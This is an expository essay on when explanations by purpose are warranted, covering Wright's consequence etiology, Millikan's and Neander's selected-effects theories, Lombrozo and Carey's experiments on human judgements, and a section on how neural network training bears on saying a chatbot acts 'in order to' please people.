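# When explanations by purpose are warranted: consequence etiology in biology, human judgement and trained neural networks

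## What is an explanation by purpose, and why does it need defending?

A teleological explanation accounts for why something exists, or why it is as it is, by citing a function, purpose or goal. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end. People accept most explanations of this kind without question: people have hearts because hearts pump blood, and telephones exist for communication. Others seem mistaken to almost any educated adult. Rain makes plants grow, but few would agree that it exists for that purpose. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, the psychologists Lombrozo and Carey (2006) used examples like these to ask what distinguishes the acceptable explanations from the rest. Philosophers of biology have worried about the question for longer, because biologists still use the language of purpose everywhere, while physicists have given it up.

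A mechanistic explanation cites prior causes, or the parts and processes that produced the thing. The same fact can have both a mechanistic explanation and an explanation by purpose. Lombrozo and Carey describe an experiment in which the psychologist Frank Keil offered children two reasons why plants are green, either that being green is better for plants and helps there be more of them, or that tiny parts in the plant mix to give the colour. Deborah Kelemen, also a psychologist, asked a similar question about whether a rock was pointy because bits of stuff had piled up on it or because being pointy kept animals from sitting on it. Both answers about the plant could be true, since knowing about the pigment doesn't tell us why plants have it. The rock's point may well keep animals off too, but that doesn't explain its shape.

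### Explaining a cause by its effect

All explanations by purpose face a problem of timing. As Garson points out in *Function and Teleology*, a kidney has to be in the body before it can filter blood, so it is unclear how the filtering could explain why the kidney is there. Aristotle, on a common reading, accepted a distinct kind of cause, the final cause, and applied it even to rocks, which in his view fall in order to reach their natural place. Modern science has no such cause. The biologist Ernst Mayr counted this apparent backward causation among four reasons why purposes remain suspect in biology. The others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), were that purposes bring in a special life-force, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and put a mind where there is none.

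The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave an account of purpose in human action that still looks right. They held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and conditions that held beforehand or at the same time. For example, when someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises, which follows from the laws of heat expansion and the fact that the glass warms before the mercury does. They argued that action toward a goal fits this pattern even though the goal lies in the future, because the person is moved by a desire to reach the goal and a belief that the action will bring it about, and has both before acting. The action can therefore happen even if the goal is never reached. Lombrozo and Carey illustrate the point with Aristotle crossing the road to get to the other side, where "the other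 side" is shorthand for an intention he had before he set out.

Hempel and Oppenheim warned that it is very easy to make up a motive once the action is over, and that a motive made up this way predicts nothing. They therefore asked for a way to test whether the agent really had the motive, and for general laws connecting that kind of motive with that kind of action.

Hempel and Oppenheim also refused to extend this defence to biology, where nobody supposes that the organism is pursuing the end. They said one cannot infer that a butterfly has its colouring from the fact that the colouring hides it from birds, or that blood contains red cells from the fact that those cells are vital for taking up oxygen. An effect's usefulness does not guarantee that anything exists to produce it. They allowed that an interest in purposes had often led biologists to important results, but they attributed much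 of the appeal of explanations by purpose to familiarity, because people know purposes from their own case and mistake the feeling of recognition for understanding.

If a purpose always needs a mind that had it beforehand, the purposes of hearts and kidneys are hard to account for. Garson describes two options. One is to follow Aquinas, who concluded that an intelligent being directs natural bodies to their ends as an archer directs an arrow. The other is to follow Kant, who in at least some passages treated purposes in nature as a guide to research and not as part of the explanation itself. Neither suits a physiologist who wants to leave God out of it and who means it literally when saying that a kidney is failing. Most defenders of purpose in biology have therefore looked for something earlier than the effect, but not an intention, for which talk of the effect could be shorthand.

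### What someone claims in naming a purpose

Someone who says that kidneys are for filtering blood may mean that filtering explains why animals have kidneys. They may also be setting a standard for kidneys. In glomerulonephritis, a swelling of the kidney's filters, the kidney fails to do what it is for, and Garson takes this to show that a function fixes what a kidney ought to do, whatever a given kidney actually does. A camera's standard comes from its manufacturer, but it is much less obvious where a kidney's comes from. The speaker may also be predicting that a kidney will take waste out of the blood that reaches it. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that explanations in general are useful to people partly because they pick out the information most likely to help with later predictions and interventions.

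One of these claims can be true when another is false. A purpose claim can be useful for prediction and still be false as an explanation of why the thing is there. For example, we can predict from the pointy rock's shape that animals will sit somewhere else, but that doesn't explain why the rock has that shape. The diseased kidney is still supposed to filter properly, even though anyone who predicted that it would do so would be wrong.

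### Functions, accidents and by-products

Noses hold up glasses, which is useful, but this effect played no part in why people have noses, and philosophers class it as a lucky accident. The throbbing noise a heart makes when it pumps is a by-product, because the pumping, not the noise, explains why there are hearts. A good theory of function should count neither effect as a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who offer a naturalistic theory also want it to explain why the trait is present and to allow for malfunction, though not all of them accept every one of these demands.

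The boundary between a function and a lucky side effect can shift. Garson notes that if a doctor hears something wrong in a patient's heartbeat and treats it in time, the sound has helped to preserve that heart, and anyone with a theory of function has to decide whether the sound has become one of the heart's functions. Feathers may have spread at first because they helped in mating displays. Later they may have improved control of body temperature, and later still they made good flight surfaces, so a lucky side effect became a reason for feathers to persist.

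The difference between these cases is their history. A feature has a consequence etiology when it came to exist, or persists, because things of its kind have a certain effect. For example, animals today have eyes because eyes let earlier animals see, and those animals left more offspring with eyes. The term comes from the philosopher Larry Wright, who built an analysis of function around it. This kind of explanation does not require causes to act backward in time, because the seeing that explains today's eyes happened in earlier animals.

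Young children explain things by purpose far more freely than educated adults, who mostly reserve such explanations for artefacts, human behaviour and the parts of living things. Children will say that clouds are for raining, that a rock is pointy to keep animals off and, in an example from Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations*, that mountains are for climbing. Some explanations by purpose are therefore mistaken, however natural they feel, and anyone who wants to keep the good ones needs a criterion for telling them from the bad.

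### How engineers train a neural network

People now also explain AI systems by purpose. They say that a chatbot apologises in order to calm the user, or that some part of a network is there to detect edges in an image. Whether these explanations are warranted depends on how training produced the behaviour or the part.

A neural network is a long calculation that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable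 numbers, and engineers do not choose them one by one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes training as starting from random values.

Engineers then need a measure of how wrong the output is, which they call the loss. For a single next word it is

loss = −log p(the word that actually came next).

If the text continued with "all", the loss in the example is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 using natural logarithms. If it continued with "that", the loss is −log 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss for a longer text is the sum of the losses for each word.

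The method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. For each weight *w*, a program works out how steeply the loss *L* would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*),

where η is the size of the step. Students at Wellesley College learn this through the picture of a walker trying to get to the bottom of a river canyon, who looks all around, finds the steepest way down and goes that way. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) uses a similar picture, a landscape in which position stands for the settings of the weights and height for the loss. The walker sees only the slope underfoot. For simple models the landscape has a single lowest point and the method finds it. For neural networks it has many hollows, so training can settle in one that is not the deepest.

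Pre-training consists of doing this over a large body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The model is trained only to predict the next token, but it learns a great deal else in the process. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by". To do well on it, a model needs weights that somehow link those three words to "flowers". In their less welcome example, a model that repeatedly sees "he" after "The professor said that" may come to associate professors only with men. The model learns that association because it lowers the loss, even though no one intended it.

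After pre-training, developers usually continue with the same calculation on a smaller and better set of examples. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) is blunt about this stage, supervised fine-tuning, and calls it "no different from pre-training" apart from the data. Reinforcement learning is another matter, because here the model produces answers of its own and the training program adjusts the weights according to a score, the reward. For some tasks the score comes from a check on whether a piece of mathematics or code is correct, an approach that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For others it comes indirectly from people. Zeng and colleagues imagine a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer recommends a polite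 apology and a reasonable explanation; the other recommends saying you were busy and letting the professor deal with it. Human labellers mark which of two such answers they prefer, and engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, fitted so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points for A means that people would choose it about 88% of the time.

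The Self-Taught Reasoner, one of three methods that *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) covers, shows most clearly how the reward changes the weights. The model generates answers, and the program discards those with a reward of zero and trains the model on the rest exactly as if they were ordinary text to predict. Other methods optimize the average reward directly, raising the probability of each answer in proportion to its score. In all of these methods, the reward is a number used to calculate the weight changes, not something the network receives like food or praise. These changes make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

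### Rain or hearts?

Suppose a model with this history answers the student by recommending a courteous apology, and an onlooker says it does so in order to please people. A mechanistic explanation is available, at least in principle, because the answer follows from the weights, the input and arithmetic (plus a random draw if the program samples its words). The question is whether the onlooker has added a second true explanation, as with the green plant, or has repeated the mistake about the rain.

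Saying that a model writes courteous apologies in order to please people could be a mistake, like saying that noses exist to hold up glasses. Letters of apology in the pre-training text are mostly courteous, and the habit may have entered the weights because it helped to predict them. In that case, the model's answer pleases people who read it, but pleasing people played no part in producing the habit. Or the explanation could be closer to saying that the heart exists to pump blood. Earlier courteous answers may have scored well because labellers liked them, and those scores may have shifted the weights towards courtesy. Pleasing people would then be part of why the habit exists. Both histories can lead to the same reply, word for word, so reading the reply is not enough to tell which one occurred.

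Even the second history would not show that the model wants to please anyone. A heart pumps blood without a desire or a belief, but on Hempel and Oppenheim's account, wanting to please someone requires both. They must be present before the answer, and there must be some way to test for them other than the answer itself.

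## How can a thing's effects explain why the thing exists?

A heart has no desire to pump blood, so if pumping explains why animals have hearts, the explanation has to run through something other than a desire. Most philosophers who work on this now start from an article that Larry Wright published in 1973. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, argues that much of the literature since then has refined Wright's idea, though several of the people refining it deny that they are doing so. Wright held that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

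(a) X is there because it does Z;

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The words "is there" are deliberately loose and can mean that X exists at all, that it is where it is, or that it has stayed there. Wright needed condition (b) to rule out cases like the binding of oxygen to haemoglobin. Oxygen is in the blood because it binds to haemoglobin, but binding is not its function, because binding is how the oxygen gets there rather than a consequence of its being there. Providing energy is a consequence of its being there, so that could be its function.

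Godfrey-Smith asks why a two-line definition was possible in 1973, when the definitions of the 1960s ran to six lines or more. Part of the answer is that philosophers had come to expect something different of an explanation. Under Hempel's standard, explaining hearts by their pumping would require deducing that hearts exist from the fact that they pump and some premises about the body, which nobody can do. Wright used a looser standard, under which an explanation cites something that rules out certain alternatives or makes them less likely, and the context determines which alternatives matter. Pumping can then help explain why there are hearts, even though no one could have deduced that hearts exist.

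### An eye, a can opener and a habit

Animals have eyes because eyes let them see, and seeing is a consequence of having eyes, so the function of eyes is seeing, according to Wright's formula. A can opener is in the kitchen drawer because it opens cans, and the cook can open cans because it is there. A dog begs at the table because begging gets it scraps, and the scraps are a consequence of the begging.

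In each of these cases, the cause comes before its effect. A young hawk has eyes because its ancestors could see with theirs, and the dog begs on Tuesday because begging brought food on Monday. Garson's example is zebra stripes, which biologists explain by saying that they deter biting flies. Stripes kept flies away from earlier zebras, which helps to explain why later zebras have them.

Most can openers exist because earlier ones opened cans and people kept buying them, but the first had no predecessors. It existed because its inventor expected it to open cans. This explanation is a design etiology, which is a consequence etiology in which someone intended the effect. The earlier cause is the inventor's expectation, as in Hempel and Oppenheim's account of human action.

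Wright's formula is usually read as making this appeal to earlier instances, but Wright rejected that reading, and the solution to the problem of timing comes from his successors. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) points out that Wright, in a 1976 book, denied that "because X does Z" amounts to "because things like X have done Z in the past". He thought X might be there now because it is true now that X does Z. Millikan complains that he never explained how a truth about the present could bring about something else in the present, and she insists that her own analysis has nothing in common with his. Godfrey-Smith nevertheless counts both analyses as versions of one idea.

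It is not entirely clear what the history explains. The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that natural selection explains facts about populations, such as why most hawks see well, but not why a particular hawk has its eyes. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, thinks Sober is probably correct but avoids the difficulty by appealing to that hawk's own ancestors, who survived to reproduce because they used their eyes.

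### Leaks, rocks and endorphins

Wright consistently distinguished functions from lucky benefits, and his formula handles the standard cases well. Noses hold up glasses, for example, but that is not why they are there, so the formula does not count it as a function. However, many other things stay where they are because of what they do, and most of them seem to have no function.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Christopher Boorse's 1976 critique of Wright. A scientist notices a break in a hose that carries gas. Before he can mend it, the escaping gas overcomes him, and the hose stays broken. Gas escapes as a consequence of the break, so condition (b) holds. The break is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it, so condition (a) holds too. Wright's formula therefore implies that the function of the break is to release gas. This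 is hard to accept, because nobody made the break for that purpose, nothing benefits from it, and we would ordinarily call it a defect.

Wright could reply that condition (a) concerns how a thing arose, not why it stays. The break arose for some other reason, perhaps old rubber. But this reply would also exclude many biological functions, because natural selection often explains why a trait has lasted, not how it first appeared. If feathers first spread because of mating displays and persist because they make good flight surfaces, we still want to say that flight is one of their functions.

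Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's examples so that it involves no people. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock, and without the larger rock's weight the current would carry the small one away. The small rock is there because it holds up the large one, and it holds up the large one as a consequence of being there. Both conditions hold, but hardly anyone would say the small rock has a function.

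Capraru discusses a case that resembles a biological cycle much more closely. Some patients harm themselves compulsively, which releases endorphins, the body's own painkillers. The endorphins are rewarding, so the patients harm themselves again and release more. Renewed self-harm is therefore a consequence of the endorphins, and the endorphins are there partly because they lead to self-harm. Wright's formula makes causing self-harm a function of the endorphins, and almost nobody would agree. Capraru does think that self-harm has the function of releasing endorphins, because the patients learned the habit through that reward. The case is a demanding test because a good theory should reject the first function and accept the second.

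Grim had published similar counterexamples in 1974, and his *Further Notes on Functions* (1977) reports that Wright seemed to recognise their force. Boorse concluded that functions are contributions to goals and need no particular history. The more common response has been to keep the requirement of a history and specify what kind it must be.

### Copies of things that worked

Millikan's repair is to require copying. She calls the result a proper function, and stated roughly, an item has F as a proper function if

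- it is a reproduction of earlier items,
- those earlier items performed F, partly because they had the properties that were reproduced, and
- the item exists because they performed F.

A hawk's eye meets the condition because it inherited its structure from eyes that let earlier hawks see. The break in the hose does not, because it is not a copy of earlier breaks that released gas. Neither does the small rock, which is not a copy of anything.

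Millikan allows a new item to have a function too. It can get what she calls a derived function from whatever produced it, if the producer normally performs its own function by making items of that sort. Capraru illustrates this with one of Millikan's favourite examples, a chameleon that changes colour to match a shade of green that none of its ancestors ever met. The pattern on its skin is not a copy of an earlier pattern, but the mechanism that made it descends from mechanisms that hid earlier chameleons, so the new pattern has the function of hiding this one. Capraru objects that this puts two definitions under one name, with nothing to show that a derived function is a function in the same sense as the original kind. The objection seems fair, but it concerns the theory's tidiness and doesn't show that the theory gets the chameleon wrong.

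Requiring copies also makes the account less general, as Godfrey-Smith points out, though he accepts the requirement for functions in biology. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that learning can give a function to a state inside an animal. If some state in the dog's brain is active when the family sits down to eat, and learning connects that state to begging because it indicates a meal, then indicating a meal becomes the state's function. This fits Wright's formula very well, since the state causes begging because it indicates a meal. But it is hard to see the state as the latest in a line of copies whose earlier members indicated meals and were recruited for doing so, because the learning rewired something that was already there. Anyone who requires copies will need a separate account of learned functions, and Garson has since offered one that counts retention as well as reproduction.

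Millikan also accepts that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, formed by a cosmic accident, would have a heart with no function, because that heart was not copied from earlier hearts. Many people find this absurd. She compares the duplicate's heart to fool's gold, which has the usual marks of gold without being gold.

### Why copying is not enough

Capraru imagines a pig whose ears once stood up so eerily in the moonlight that they frightened off a wolf. The pig survived and bred. Its descendant Porky has copies of those ears, and would not exist if they hadn't scared the wolf. Yet scaring wolves isn't what pigs' ears are for. Millikan makes the same point by asking how many people a love of speed would have to save from car accidents, by luck, before it acquired a function.

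The usual answer is that lucky effects, however many there are, don't give a trait a function without selection. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defends the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan's full theory also includes selection. Selection requires that animals in the population differed, and that those with the trait left more offspring because of the effect. Pigs with eerie ears didn't spread at the expense of other pigs by frightening wolves, so frightening wolves isn't a function of Porky's ears. Endorphins didn't become part of human bodies by perpetuating self-harm, so that isn't their function either. This view, called the selected-effects theory, is older than Wright's article. According to Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, the French philosopher Edmond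 Goblot proposed a version of it at the beginning of the twentieth century.

Selection also separates functions from incidental benefits. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the biologist Richard Levins. In many invertebrates, warmth speeds up development and produces smaller adults, apparently as an unavoidable result of their metabolism. Fruit flies need to be larger where the air is dry, because larger flies lose moisture less easily. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot areas are also the humid ones, so the flies turn out large where they need to be. Around Puerto Rico, the hot areas are dry, so the same metabolism makes the flies small where being small is dangerous. Godfrey-Smith concludes that even in the Middle Eastern flies, the metabolism doesn't have the function of adjusting body size to the climate, because it would be there whether or not it helped.

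One objection to the selection requirement is that William Harvey identified the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing of natural selection, so natural selection cannot be part of what "function" means. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, like the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, rather than analysing the meaning of the word. People could talk about water before they knew any chemistry. Neander thinks this reply concedes too much. She holds that analysing concepts is a proper job for philosophers of science, and that the concept to analyse here is the one that the relevant scientists use.

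The selection requirement is harder to apply to tools. Neander extends the theory to them by treating a designer's choice as another kind of selection, and Goblot had done something similar. Capraru objects that a designer's choice has little in common with natural selection, and that designers often build the first thing they think of, without selecting it from alternatives. The theory began with one formula for eyes, can openers and begging dogs, but it now needs either two senses of "selection" or a narrower range of cases.

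### Vestiges

Natural selection has favoured many traits for effects that no longer matter. Penguins have wings partly because wings enabled their remote ancestors to fly. If any past selection is enough to give a trait a function, then penguins' wings have the function of flight, and every penguin's wings fail to perform it.

The textbook example is the human appendix, which Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) describe in *Sex and Death* as a relic of selection in distant ancestors, in whom it housed bacteria that broke down cellulose. Capraru cites research suggesting that the appendix shelters useful bacteria during gut infections, so it may not be the best example. A penguin's wing is a clearer case, although it also has a current use, in diving.

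Godfrey-Smith therefore restricts the theory to recent selection. On his account, a trait's functions are the effects that have led recent natural selection to maintain it. Recent selection has maintained penguins' wings because they help in diving, so their function is diving, not flight. The restriction also makes sense of the distinction biologists commonly draw between a trait's evolutionary explanation, which covers how it first became established, and its functional explanation, which covers why it has lately persisted. Griffiths made a parallel proposal in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, where he looked to the last period long enough to matter for the trait's evolution.

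The proposal has difficulty with traits that selection has not recently maintained. The philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined moths whose wing pattern hides them from birds. Moths with a better pattern appear from time to time, but they always die for unrelated reasons; Capraru suggests that someone sprayed insecticide where they lived. The old pattern has therefore survived by accident, not because selection favoured it over its rivals. It still hides the moths, and most people would still say that this is what it is for. The proposal implies that they are wrong, and Godfrey-Smith accepts this. If traits last mainly through inertia, he writes, then many statements about functions are false, and for anyone who wants functions to be explanatory "there is no avoiding risks of this sort".

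Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, thinks Godfrey-Smith's answer excludes too many traits, because many with obvious functions may have persisted through a lack of variation, or through selection for some other effect. Schwartz proposes asking instead whether the trait has continued to be useful. Godfrey-Smith's answer is consistent, but it makes it hard to be certain about any single trait. Whether "the pattern is for camouflage" is true would depend on whether rival patterns happened to appear recently and why they disappeared, which nobody could learn by watching birds hunt moths.

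### How a history makes failure possible

Wright said that the function of a dashboard button is to work the windscreen washer, even if the button came from the factory broken. This seems to conflict with his own condition (b), since nothing happens as a consequence of a broken button's being there. Grim gives similar cases. Snowball, a white, blue-eyed cat, is deaf, but the function of her ears is still to let her hear. The function of a crab's claws is to ward off attackers, even if the crab lives alone in an aquarium and will never meet any.

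Millikan regards such cases as the strongest reason for looking to history. She argues that resemblance to working items can't explain why a defective item falls under a norm. Driftwood can look just like an oar without being a bad oar, and a can opener built on an entirely new principle can be defective even if it looks like no other can opener. Nor can the explanation be that things of the same kind usually succeed, because mating displays may typically fail to attract a mate, and most sperm never fertilise an egg.

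Defining a defective heart as one that doesn't pump under normal conditions still relies on history, because the sensible reading of "normal conditions" for mice is the conditions in which their abilities actually helped mice to survive. Millikan argues that "normal" can't mean "conditions in which the heart works properly", which would be circular, and that it can't mean average conditions either. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, average conditions for a mouse would be those of outer space.

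On the historical theory, a diseased heart's ancestry determines what it is supposed to do. The heart exists because its owner's ancestors had hearts that pumped. This is true even if it cannot pump, so it can have the function of pumping and fail to perform it.

The philosopher Paul Davies doubts that the theory can account for malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that selection theorists sort traits into kinds by their functions, so something that cannot perform the function does not belong to the kind. A heart that can't pump would then not be a heart, and so could not be a malfunctioning one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies by adding a condition about structure to what makes something a member of the kind. Millikan's appeal to descent also seems to help, because a thing can descend from hearts without being able to do what they did. Davies and Arno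 Wouters also doubt that biologists need a notion of malfunction when they attribute functions, but even if they are right, physicians use one every day.

### Is this still explanation by purpose?

Darwin used the phrase "final causes" for the functions of living parts in his notebooks and throughout his life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, but his contemporaries disagreed about whether he had revived teleology or abolished it. The biologist Michael Ghiselin thinks he abolished it, and has charged that theories like Wright's trivialise the subject. Suppose someone explains a hawk's eyes by listing the occasions on which its ancestors saw prey, caught it and bred. Each event on the list caused later events in the ordinary way, so the explanation is mechanistic, and calling it teleological adds only a label. The list also makes it seem a coincidence that animals have so many parts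 that suit their needs, which is what first led people to explain those parts by purposes.

Defenders of the theory can agree that all the causes are ordinary, since they wanted an account without backward causation or special life-forces. But they can deny that the list of causes is the explanation. If a hawk's ancestor had caught a different mouse on a different day, hawks would still have eyes. The events share a type of effect, helping an animal see, and animals whose parts had this effect left more offspring than animals whose parts did not. That pattern across many lives explains why the surviving parts are of a kind that helps their owners see, so the match no longer looks like a coincidence.

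This reply depends on selection. The broken hose case involves one leak and one unconscious scientist, with no competing hoses and no pattern of success. Calling the leak's effect its function would add nothing to the causal explanation, so Ghiselin's charge is much stronger against Wright's original formula than against the selected-effects theory.

Selection can be too complicated for the reply to work so neatly. In 2022 Joshua Christie and colleagues argued that a trait may be helpful when rare and harmful when common, or may change the environment that selects it, and that such cases are widespread. In such cases, no single benefit explains why the trait is there. Samir Okasha answered that the problem is less severe if populations usually settle into a stable balance. Garson answered that we often need to cite a trait's recent or partial contribution to survival and reproduction, even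 when the full explanation is more complicated.

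## Do people require that the function helped bring the thing about?

Wright's formula is an account of when an explanation by purpose is legitimate, and it could be right even if nobody reasoned with it. It also suggests the psychological hypothesis that people accept such an explanation only when they think the effect helped to bring the thing about. Lombrozo and Carey tested this hypothesis in five experiments, mostly with Harvard students. They found good evidence that most people require this causal role, and weaker evidence that people also require something else.

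Psychologists had usually explained adults' judgements by subject matter. Keil, Kelemen and the anthropologist Scott Atran disagreed about how people come to accept explanations by purpose for artefacts and parts of animals and to reject them for rocks, but they agreed that adults draw the line there. However, subject matter and history usually go together. People generally assume that someone designed a teapot's handle, that natural selection or God gave animals their eyes, and that nothing of the sort shaped a rock. Someone who rejects the explanation of the pointy rock may be reacting to its being a rock or to its presumed history. Features of the same teapot can have different histories, so the handle has an explanation by purpose but an accidental scratch on the spout does not. Earlier experimenters had told people what the object was but not how it got its feature, so their results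 fit either account.

If history matters, it is still unclear which histories count. People might require a design etiology, and so accept the explanation "some caves are large because large caves echo" only if someone enlarged the caves to get echoes. Kelemen and DiYanni had found that children were more likely to accept an explanation by purpose for things they thought someone or something had created, which suggests such a requirement. Alternatively, people might accept any consequence etiology, whether or not anyone intended the effect.

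### Sally's caves

Lombrozo and Carey wrote sets of stories in which the same outcome comes about in different ways. In one set, Sally owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves, and the tourists like caves large enough to echo. By the end of each version, all of Sally's caves are large.

- In the design version, Sally enlarges the caves so that they will echo more loudly.
- In the popularity version, Sally doesn't know that tourists prefer large caves because of the echo. She notices only that the large caves are everyone's favourites, and she enlarges the rest.
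- In the accident version, Sally is reinforcing the caves to make them safer and enlarges them by mistake. The tourists are delighted, because the caves now echo.

Lombrozo and Carey call the popularity version a non-intentional consequence etiology. The echo made a difference, because if large caves hadn't echoed, the tourists wouldn't have preferred them and Sally would have left the small ones alone. But she wasn't trying to produce echoes. In the accident version, the caves would have ended up large even if large caves didn't echo.

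After each story, participants read a question, such as "Why are Sally's caves large?", and judged five answers separately. The purpose answer was "Because larger caves produce audible echoes". Another answer was that Sally wanted the caves that way, and a third was that she had enlarged them. The other two gave irrelevant facts, such as Sally's dislike of sandwiches. Participants could accept any number of answers, and they rated how satisfying each accepted answer was from 1 to 7.

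Other stories had the same three versions but concerned satellite dishes, cats' ears, gophers' claws, garden rocks and so on. The participants in Experiment 1 were 36 Harvard undergraduates. Each read three stories, with a different kind of history, object and feature in each. The percentages who accepted each answer were:

| Answer | Design | Popularity | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature has this useful effect | 86 | 50 | 17 |
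| The person wanted it that way | 89 | 92 | 17 |
| The person made it that way | 100 | 92 | 97 |

Hardly anyone accepted the irrelevant answers, so the students weren't just agreeing with whatever they read. Their willingness to explain an object by its usefulness didn't differ reliably between artefacts, animal parts and natural things such as caves. Once they knew the history, they were about as willing to explain a rock this way as they were to explain a hat. They mostly refused to explain hats and spades this way when these had become useful by accident, although both are typical artefacts.

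In the popularity stories, people split evenly between accepting and rejecting the purpose answer, which fits neither hypothesis about history. Nearly everyone should have rejected it if people insisted on design, or accepted it if any consequence etiology were enough. Even those who accepted it found it less satisfying than people did in the design stories, with an average rating of 4.2 against 5.8.

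The finding about subject matter is less secure than the finding about history. Only 12 students judged each combination of history and object, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A person also alters something in every story, so readers may have come to think of Sally's caves as artefacts. Lombrozo and Carey accept this possibility, but reply that being an artefact is not enough to make people accept the purpose answer, since people rejected it for artefacts in the accident stories. That seems right, but it leaves open how people would judge a cave that nobody had touched.

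### Why half the readers said no

The popularity stories are roundabout, and perhaps half the readers missed the part the function played in bringing the thing about. Experiment 2 tested this with 32 students, who each read two popularity stories. In one, Fred is a genetic engineer who sells weed-eating gophers. Customers prefer gophers with pointy claws because the claws damage the roots of weeds. Fred doesn't know this, but he sees that pointy claws sell and gives them to all his gophers. After judging the usual answers, the students said whether it was true that Fred probably wouldn't have given the gophers pointy claws if pointy claws didn't damage roots.

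People agreed 81% of the time that the damage to roots had made the difference, but they accepted the purpose answer only 53% of the time. Even among those who rejected it, about 70% agreed about the damage. Drawing attention to this point didn't make people more likely to accept the purpose answer, which 56% accepted for the first story they read and 50% for the second. They don't seem to have been guessing, since 28 of the 32 gave the same verdict both times. People have fairly stable opinions about these cases but disagree with one another.

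Only three people accepted the purpose answer while denying that the function had made a difference. Lombrozo and Carey take this as a sign that people treat a causal role as necessary. This evidence is thin, because few people denied the causal role at all and the statistical link between the two judgements was not significant in either story. The accident stories in Experiment 1 are better evidence. Even there, 6 of the 36 students accepted an explanation by an effect that had played no part in the history, so most people apply the requirement, but not all do.

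A "no" in these experiments is also hard to interpret, because the instructions told participants to accept an answer if it was true of the story *and* addressed the question. Someone could think that the echoes did lead to the caves being large, but still say "no" because a question about what Sally did to her caves should be answered with Sally's reasons. Her reason was that large caves were popular, and this wasn't one of the answers offered.

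### Lemurs and more gophers

Lombrozo and Carey suspected that the popularity stories were unconvincing because they describe an unusual sequence of events. If we hear that large caves echo and that visitors like echoes, we can guess that an owner who knows this will enlarge her caves. It is much harder to guess that an owner who doesn't know it will enlarge them too, because we would need to know that visitors choose caves by their echo and that she follows their choices without understanding them. The design stories therefore differed from the popularity stories both in involving an intention to produce the effect and in following a familiar pattern, a property Lombrozo and Carey call generality.

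Experiment 3 tested whether people need an intention by comparing artificial with natural selection. Students know both processes, but only artificial selection involves an intention. In one pair of stories, a lemur hunts insects in dim light. In the artificial version, anthropologists fear that the species will die out and breed from the lemurs with the largest eyes. In the natural version, lemurs with larger eyes catch more insects, live longer and leave more offspring. Each of 36 students read one story and judged answers to why today's lemurs have large eyes. If people needed an intention, they should have accepted the purpose answer more often for artificial selection. But 78% accepted it for artificial selection and 94% for natural selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

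This counts against the idea that people insist on design, but there are other ways to read it. Students may have recognised the wording after years of hearing biology teachers explain traits by their functions. Some may also think of natural selection as a kind of designer. None of them accepted the answer that the lemurs themselves had wanted large eyes, which is reassuring, but no answer mentioned God or a purposeful nature. According to a table in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, the statement that a structure exists in order to perform a function is a misconception if the speaker thinks a designer intended it, and the difference between such cases lies in the consequence etiology behind the words. We can't tell which etiology students have in mind just from their accepting the purpose answer about the lemur's eyes.

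The lemur stories differ from the cave stories in more than familiarity. For example, they have no one who links the benefit to the feature without knowing about the benefit. Experiment 4 avoided this problem by keeping the story the same and changing only what people read before it. The participants were 72 members of the Harvard summer community. Half read only the popularity story about claws. The other half read two similar stories first. Someone in this group might learn that Fred's customers like gophers with big appetites, which eat more weeds, and gophers with large noses, which are better at smelling out weeds. In each story, Fred notices what sells and makes more of it without knowing why it sells. Acceptance of the purpose answer was 58% in the group that read only the claws story and 81% in the group that read all three.

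Lombrozo and Carey tested whether simply reading about one useful feature after another makes people more inclined to mention usefulness. They gave 18 more people three accident stories in a row. Only three people accepted the purpose answer, no more than one would expect from Experiment 1.

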